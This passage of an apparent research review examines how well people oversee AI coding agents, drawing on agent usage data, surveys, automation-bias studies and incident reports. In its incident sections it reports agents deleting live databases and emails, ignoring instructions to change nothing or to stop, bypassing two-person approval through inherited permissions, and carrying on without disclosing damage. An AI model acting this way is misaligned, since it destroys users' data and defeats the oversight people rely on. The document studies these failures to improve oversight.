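All of these results come from a simulation in which the supervisor learns of errors promptly, even while the AI is working alone. That assumption avoids the problem that, when defects are silent, a clean record may just mean that nobody has looked. A clean record is a reason to hand back control only if somebody would have noticed an error. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection could let errors accumulate before the supervisor takes over, which might make continued supervision more valuable. They also leave out emergencies that call for an immediate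 override. Their simulated supervisor reliably follows its policy for taking over, whereas a person may see the same errors and not take over.

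## How much do users of AI agents check as they gain experience?

Anthropic has published the largest counts of how often users approve an AI agent's actions, refuse them, or interrupt the agent while it works. In these counts, which cover Claude Code, experienced users approve fewer actions one by one than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. It is less clear whether they oversee the agent differently or just oversee it less.

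### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could not read the sessions because of privacy rules, so Claude made any classifications that required judgment, such as how complex a task was. The main oversight figures are simpler counts of how often users let the agent run without approvals and how often they stopped it.

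Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working to the moment it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. But the longest turns grew quickly. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that it partly reflects growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

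When Anthropic announced the change to auto mode in August 2026, it reported that users approve 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, so the agent acts without prompts and without the classifier that checks actions in auto mode.

Many users who keep the prompts have also written standing permissions, which tell the agent not to ask about certain commands again. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer directly. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command, and another 43% who allow everything run through a general-purpose programming language such as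 Python. The Python rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. OpenAI found the same rule among a "sizable minority" of internal users of its programming agent, Codex.

The 97% approval rate is only weak evidence that users aren't checking, because careful reviewers would also approve most commands. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Users also have more reasons to reject plans than commands. A plan comes once per task, in ordinary language, and a user may reject a safe one because they wanted something else. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but it was also explaining why its own classifier should replace them as reviewers. Its trial with 1,053 paid testers, covered in the next section, is a better test of whether people check, because the researchers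 knew which command was dangerous.

There is still reason to worry about the figure, because standing permissions remove routine commands from the prompts. The remaining commands should be more unusual, so users ought to refuse more of them. Yet Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate. Perhaps the agent had improved in the meantime, or the people still answering prompts were mostly beginners with little idea of what to refuse. The two posts don't give enough detail to tell.

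### Different oversight, or less of it?

Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. A user on auto-approve has to interrupt to stop an action, so a rising interruption rate suggests that these users are watching. On this view, users can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters.

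Switching to auto-approve could raise the interruption rate even if users became no more watchful, because they can no longer stop an action by refusing to approve it. But for the shift from 20% to 40% auto-approve to explain the whole rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, users would need to interrupt about 21% of turns on auto-approve and only 1% of the rest. That seems unlikely, so experienced users probably do interrupt more under the same settings, which supports Anthropic's view.

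However, people interrupt for many reasons. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

People also seem to be less involved in difficult work. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which explains why people check less but doesn't make it safe to do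 so.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions could easily be a good sign, because a better agent needs less correction. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and it may have counted some sessions with unnoticed defects as successes.

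*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent records, from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in Claude Code sessions, and the rate stayed fairly stable over time. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the code that users kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than half within eight months. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents' autonomy is growing faster than users' oversight.

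Their data also include many instances of oversight that Anthropic's two headline rates leave out. After about 46% of prompts, users objected to what the agent had done by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting that something was broken. They did this about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote some themselves, so users who let an agent run can evidently still be demanding about the result.

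Users may complain about faults they can see, such as a button that does nothing, but miss security holes, which can go unnoticed for years. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits this explanation.

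Nearly 15% of interrupted turns in the logs ended just as the agent had finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although that step makes up only 0.1% of its actions. This fits the high rejection rate for plans. Some interruptions therefore come from users reading a proposal, and aren't evidence of whether anyone watches the work that follows.

### What the logs leave out

If a log shows no interruptions, the user may have read every line or been away from the screen. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, tries to measure involvement more directly. In 83% of the very longest Claude Code turns, the user was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. But this measure counts someone reading quietly as inactive. Jellyfish also treats user input as the boundary between turns, so long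 turns will almost always contain little typing.

Anthropic's auto-approve figures also compare users at different levels of experience, and anyone who quit early is missing from the later levels. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If nobody changes their habits, but 16 of the 20 stay and only 24 of the 80 do, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone learning to trust the agent. The auto-approvers would have to be nearly three times as likely to stay, so quitting probably doesn't explain the whole rise in Anthropic's figures, but it could explain a good part of it.

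The users who reached 750 sessions were unusual. Anthropic published the auto-approve figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750.

The most important missing number is how many faults went uninterrupted. Suppose users interrupt only when they see a fault worth stopping. With invented fault rates, Anthropic's interruption rates are compatible with very different results:

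| | New user | Experienced user, similar tasks | Experienced user, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a fault worth stopping | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Turns interrupted | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Faults stopped | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Faults missed per 1,000 turns | 50 | 10 | 160 |

An experienced user could be catching nearly all faults or missing three times as many as a beginner. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Many users do delegate hard tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours.

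Later records may be harder to interpret. Anthropic's February figures come from a time when users had to turn approvals off themselves. Auto mode is now the default for many customers, so a beginner may see few approval prompts without having chosen to.

### What developers report

Logs cannot record how much users read, but researchers can ask them in surveys. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 current users of programming agents in August and September 2026. Just over half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that people could not read line by line fast enough to keep up with what agents produce.

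Respondents were less careful about what the agent did while writing the code. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, reading passwords or connecting to outside services, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without looking closely. Among those who read code carefully, 61% did so, and the difference between them and the other respondents could easily be chance. Reading the finished code may not reveal that the agent deleted a folder or copied a password.

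Some of this is reasonable, since many actions are familiar and harmless. But Wu and colleagues found that respondents who granted agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. If experienced users were moving their attention sensibly, one might expect those who give agents more freedom to be more selective about the requests that still reach them.

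They may have been watching the agent instead. In the survey, 57% said they watched its output and intervened when needed, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether such people pay less attention to prompts. But respondents' reasons for intervening suggest that watching is a poor substitute for approving. About two-thirds stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and roughly half because it chose a bad approach or changed more than they had asked. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Approval prompts exist largely to catch such commands, which may take effect before anyone can interrupt. So users who move from approving to interrupting may keep the agent on course more effectively but prevent less sudden damage.

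Knowing the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other respondents. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Perhaps people who review actions less closely have more problems with agents, and learn of incidents that way.

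These are self-reports from people who still use agents, so, like the logs, they leave out people who quit. Respondents may also have made themselves sound more careful than they are. And some users may have handed part of the checking to the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions with two other programming tools, in which developers delegated writing code and part of the work of understanding and validating it.

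### Faults that got through

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where oversight had failed or might fail. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) They gathered 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. In 158 of these, people suffered confirmed harm, and the rest described security holes or weaknesses. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten working code with placeholders and leaked passwords.

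Auto-approval was a cause in 80 reports, or 28%. Turning off prompts may well be dangerous, but this figure can't show that it is. If users auto-approve in a quarter of sessions, about a quarter of accidents would involve auto-approval even if it made no difference. Measuring the added risk would require knowing how many sessions with and without prompts ended harmlessly.

In 31 reports, part of the problem was that the prompts gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt may not show what the script contains. In one session, a user wanted to change a single word in a file. Codex showed them a dense line of code to approve, with an option never to be asked about that editing command again. Reading the prompt more carefully would help only a user who could work out what the command would do to their files.

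In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% later and 8% never. The share who never noticed is almost certainly higher, because people rarely report damage they haven't discovered. Even users who noticed at once were often too late to undo the harm. Of the cases where the chance of recovery was known, 40% involved permanent loss. Users also couldn't rely on the agent to tell them, since it carried on as if nothing had happened in about two-thirds of the cases where its reaction was known.

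Researchers in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied dealt with errors that were harder to recognise than a missing folder, because the results looked convincing. The researchers were testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, and they examined the records after each run instead of watching it live. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent the whole group.

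That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range. Anyone checking only the answer would have passed it. The researchers found the shortcut by checking how the agent had reached its result, and they recognized the error because they knew how the laboratory did such calculations. Anthropic measures experience by the number of Claude Code sessions, which reflects familiarity with the tool rather than knowledge of the subject. Someone with 750 sessions and no training in biology might have accepted the answer immediately.

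Even an expert's check can miss errors. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher quickly checked this kind of data by plotting the left and right front legs to see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. But agents sometimes moved data between two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one, which could shift every label by one video frame. The code would still run without errors, and the plot would still look right.

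## When people do check, do they find the fault?

The biologist who plotted the fly's front legs did check the agent's work, but that plot could not have shown an error of one video frame. In other cases, the fault is visible in what the person checks, and they still miss it. If an experiment records only whether people responded, researchers can't distinguish those who looked and missed the fault from those who didn't look.

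### Following the machine against the evidence

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

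Each session contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives these averages:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
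| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The missed events are errors of omission, and they could easily come from not looking, since the joystick needed constant attention. Obeying the false instructions, an error of commission, is harder to explain that way. Students told to reset a gauge knew exactly where to look, and one glance would have shown that the gauge was normal. Yet nine of the 39 students with usable results obeyed all six false instructions, and only one obeyed none.

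Excessive faith in the aid doesn't seem to be the reason. The students thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Those who felt the aid had let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The aid still raised their scores overall. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. That makes the aid worth having if only the total matters, but an overseer's job is to catch the 12 events it mishandled.

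Professional pilots behaved much like the students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. The same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

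So the pilots knew the rule and had the evidence in the cockpit. They may have ignored the other indicators, or glanced at them and seen what they expected. Telling which happened requires a record of where people look.

### Looking without noticing

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) recorded looking and noticing separately. They asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Each picture appeared blurred, and a student could sharpen only a small square at a time by moving the mouse. This let the computer record how much of each picture the student uncovered and how long it took.

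Twenty of the students received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. The other 22 students worked alone and saw no marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures but left out five defects in the last 80.

Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average (66%), and students working alone found 4.2 of them (85%). Yet both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each picture and spent about the same time on it, speeding up from roughly 19 seconds a picture at the start to 11 at the end. Both groups also reported working hard and feeling responsible for the task.

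The evidence is weaker than this summary makes it sound. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. The formal comparisons of area and time cover only the first three-quarters of the session, before the robot made any mistakes, although the groups' average search times were similar in the last quarter too. Students can also uncover part of a picture without looking at it.

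Earlier research makes the result more believable. Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed the assistant's error, but missed the error and afterwards did not know what the information had been. They also cite a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display that shows the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for that part of the flight.

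Cymek and colleagues attribute their result to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own, but I would not rule out a simpler explanation.

The students working alone had 96 defects to find, with at least one in about a quarter of the pictures. The students who followed the robot had only five unmarked defects to find in 320 pictures, and none in the first hour. They may have missed more because unmarked defects were so rare.

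### Why people miss rare faults

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in displays somewhat like the images at an airport security checkpoint. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists other searches in which researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect, including searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms.

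Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff replicated the effect in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Their 20 participants, all young adults, looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Ten of them could give only one answer to each display, and the first three columns below show those ten people's averages.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ |
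|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

The last column applies a standard formula from signal detection theory to those averages. It measures how well people can tell targets from everything else:

d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The result is nearly the same in every row, so people seem to have stayed equally good at telling tools from toys. They became less willing to say a tool was there, so they missed more tools and raised fewer false alarms.

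*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", with no clear change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so weaker results may have gone unpublished and the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

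Some shift in this direction is sensible. To keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, people should report a fault only if what they see is more likely with a fault than without one by at least this factor:

(chance of no fault ÷ chance of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

When a miss and a false alarm are equally serious, the factor is 1 if half of the cases are faulty and 99 if one in a hundred is. But if one in a hundred is faulty and a miss is 99 times as serious as a false alarm, the factor is 1 again, and the overseer should be as suspicious as if half of the cases were faulty. People learn from experience how often faults occur much faster than they learn how serious a fault is, so they may well demand too much evidence.

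Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but pressed the wrong key, so they let their other ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. After corrections, these participants missed 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools as targets became rarer, a difference that could be due to chance. They had seen many of the tools but had pressed "absent" out of habit.

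That problem would be easy to fix, but later attempts have been less successful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that it mattered much in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan rather than under three, and where one comprehensive study had found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

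Approval prompts are more like the laboratory task than like radiology. The user gives the same quick answer nearly every time, and an agent may run a command at once, so a user who realises a second later that it was dangerous may not be able to take the answer back.

Boredom may contribute too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, the rarity of targets did little to predict misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. However, Dewis and colleagues doubt that mind wandering is the whole explanation, and their "rare" targets appeared in one display in ten, which is more often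 than most overseers encounter a fault.

Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. In experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback. This is mildly encouraging for people looking for silent defects, who seldom find out what they missed. But a user who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong may treat that as confirmation, even if the command did damage they can't see.

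Most of these experiments used targets that appeared at least 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets by analysing millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the difference. Overseers will often have the same problem, since someone who has never seen an agent leak a password may not recognise the command that does it.

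### One dangerous command

In a trial reported in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people catch a rare fault in an approval prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

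Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The other 910 approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. (Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.)

With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain what the figure measures, because the research company recorded whether testers approved the command, not whether they read it. Some may have recognised the danger but reasoned, correctly, that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. People working on real projects might refuse more often, because they have files or customers to lose. But they might also refuse less often, because the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which ought to make people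 more careful, and because real dangerous commands are often less obvious.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command early or late, or how it chose when to show it. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Approval fatigue could explain the fall, but so could the rarity of harmful commands, since someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has fairly good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

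Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers in the trial refused safe commands, which matters because a person who refuses prompts at random will stop a few dangerous ones. Claude Code users in general reject 3% of prompts. If the testers refused ordinary commands at a similar rate, they were almost six times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as an ordinary one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts.

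### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

Dissanayake and colleagues conducted 12 interviews, which led them to run an experiment with 36 participants. The experiment gave people much better conditions for checking than an approval prompt does. Participants had a short piece of code to examine, a written list of requirements, a place to run their own tests, and an agent that would answer questions. They moved on to the next task when they were satisfied.

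Each participant completed six small programming tasks, such as totalling members' bills or making class registers, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and visibly broken code for the third, in an order that varied between participants. The correct code and the code with the silent defect both passed a set of automatic checks. The visibly broken code failed, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

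In the first round, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 cases (28%). After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 cases (51%) in the second round.

These rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants caught a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 caught a scheduling program that merged two classes when one began as the other ended. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits the suspicion that knowing the subject matters more than knowing the tool.

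Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that can all pass for oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what an observer can see them do, such as rereading the requirements, running the code or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find the defect and fix it.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

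Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing one person's ratings with each other. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others, so a manager could not have used the ratings to identify the careful programmers.

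Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have been spent repairing the code, so the result doesn't mean that five more minutes of checking would have found the defect. Participants also spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A usage log that counts time without typing as inactivity would therefore make participants look less engaged on the tasks where they fixed the defect. Eye-tracking data from smart glasses and heart and breathing data from a watch did not reliably distinguish successful checks from failed ones.

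A visible failure may have made people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers call this difference suggestive, which seems right. Only six people contributed the 11 cases, and three more catches would have raised the rate from 9% to 36%. The difference also appeared only when the researchers split the cases by timing. Overall, participants caught about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after.

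These catch rates are probably all higher than they would be in ordinary work. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third failed visibly, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. One said the first-round results suggested the questions might contain a trap. A programmer whose agent makes a serious mistake once in several hundred tasks has less reason to be suspicious. However, another participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

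### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in all 71 cases with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

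Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly, which makes 28.

Almost everyone checked something. The most common failure, in 25 cases, was not checking anything that mattered. In 23 cases, participants ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. Neither was likely to help in the billing task. The test that would reveal the fault was to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and see whether the total came to zero. To think of it, a person had to wonder whether the program handled refunds properly.

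Some participants also asked the agent to write the tests. This can work, but an agent that misunderstood a requirement when writing the code may misunderstand it again when writing the tests. Someone who runs those tests and sees them pass may therefore learn very little, despite doing a lot of visible checking. One participant who ran the tests and the compulsory checks said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

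Participants did better in the second round because their checks were more effective. They went beyond the compulsory checks about as often as before (about 91% of cases, compared with 92% in the first round), but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may explain some of this, as may the warning that their earlier work had contained mistakes.

In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the wrong answer on their screen meant. This was the experiment's clearest example of looking without noticing, and it was fairly uncommon. In another four cases, participants recognised the defect but still handed over incorrect code.

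## Why do people who notice a problem fail to step in?

In the experiment with silent defects, programmers sometimes recognised a defect and still handed over the faulty code, even though they had no time pressure. Overseers of a running system usually have a harder choice, because the damage may occur before they decide, and they may have no working way to stop it.

Reports of accidents tend not to distinguish people who saw a problem but could not have acted from those who could have acted and didn't, sometimes for good reasons. Telling the first group to be more alert would achieve nothing.

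### When nobody could have stopped it

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented failures of AI systems, from chatbots to programming agents, into 12 types, two of which concern intervention. In the 60 incidents classed as "no timely intervention", the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect. The system was acting with a high degree of autonomy in 54 of them. In the 42 incidents classed as "intervention or handoff failure", somebody tried to stop the system or transfer control to a person, and the attempt didn't work. Seventeen of these involved a high degree of autonomy.

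An incident can belong to more than one type, so the two together account for at most 15% of the collection. This share doesn't measure how often such failures happen, because an agent that someone stops in time rarely makes the news.

In one case, a programming agent working on a routine task deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. To save the data, a user would have had to read the command, understand it and stop the agent within that time. The realistic chance to step in came earlier, when the agent obtained an access key that could delete live data. Even then, a user was unlikely to see the danger, because the key was meant for managing web domains and nothing indicated that it could also delete data.

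In another case, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent start deleting emails from her inbox. She noticed the problem, judged it correctly and repeatedly told the agent from her phone to stop, but it carried on. By the time she got to her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. A bot at an Australian telecommunications company likewise kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

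Two better-known incidents are slightly different. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to change nothing, but it deleted the company's live database, and the founder found out afterwards. Wang and colleagues class this as "insufficient control", because the agent ignored a limit the user had set in advance. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions when it took on a bug, which let it skip the two-person approval that such changes normally need. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, taking an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues class this as "overextension of delegated authority".

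Both organisations had tried to build in a way to intervene. But an instruction typed to an agent is, as Wang and colleagues put it, a request that the agent weighs against others, so it can't block the agent from acting. At Amazon, a second person could have refused the change, but the agent's permissions didn't require anyone to ask for a second person's approval.

Incident records often don't make clear whether a person had a chance to step in. The two databases that Wang and colleagues used don't record how many actions the agent had taken since a person was last involved or whether it had to stop for approval. Some overseers may also have lost the skill to take over, and a stop button can't restore it.

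### How sure does an overseer need to be?

An overseer who can stop the machine will seldom be certain that it is going wrong. Let *p* be the chance that there is a fault, *F* the cost of a needless interruption, and *L* the loss that stopping a faulty machine prevents. Leaving the machine alone costs *p* × *L* on average, and stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Stopping is therefore better when:

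*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*)

If a missed fault does nine times as much harm as a needless interruption, the overseer should step in whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. When the chance is 11%, about eight in nine interruptions will turn out to be unnecessary, so colleagues who see only the interruptions may think the overseer was wrong to step in, even though it was the right decision each time.

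The 10% threshold is based on everyone's losses. But, as with skipped checks, most of the loss from a fault often falls on someone else, while all the lost time and awkward explanations from stopping fall on the overseer.

| What the overseer takes into account | *F* | *L* | Steps in above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both costs | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The same, but stopping works only half the time | 1 | 4.5 | 18% |
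| All of *F*, a tenth of *L* | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| The same, with blame doubling the cost of a needless stop | 2 | 0.9 | 69% |
| A tenth of *F*, all of *L* | 0.1 | 9 | 1% |

Suppose the chance of a fault is 30%. Stopping the machine causes an average loss of 0.7 and prevents an average loss of 2.7, so it is worthwhile for the group as a whole. But an overseer who bears all of the first loss and only a tenth of the second gives up 0.7 to save 0.27, and does better to leave the machine running, even if they understand the risk perfectly well. The last row shows the opposite problem. That overseer will be blamed for any accident but loses little by causing delays, and so stops the machine at almost any sign of a fault.

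People could therefore fail to step in because they think *p* is low, think *F* is high, or discount *L*. They might also be reluctant to act for reasons that aren't in the calculation.

### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines try to spare pilots this calculation with a rule. If the aircraft hasn't settled into a steady descent by a certain height, perhaps because it is too fast or off its flight path, the approach is "unstable" and the crew must go around. This means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

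In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimated that 3.5 to 4% of landing approaches are unstable and found that crews followed the rule to abandon them in only about 3% of cases. In 10,000 approaches, roughly 400 are unstable, and crews abandon about a dozen of those.

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach. Those who had both landed from one and gone around in the past five years described one or the other, chosen at random. Many who landed had noticed the problem. Where their aircraft had strayed from its flight path, 69% said the crew had actively considered or discussed the deviation. Of all those who landed, 46% said they had discussed going around.

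| Pilots with experience of both | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the problem as risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Confident they could perform a go-around (out of 6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Expected company support for a go-around (out of 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Generally willing to challenge the crew (out of 6) | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| Felt peer or professional pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
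| Said their company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |

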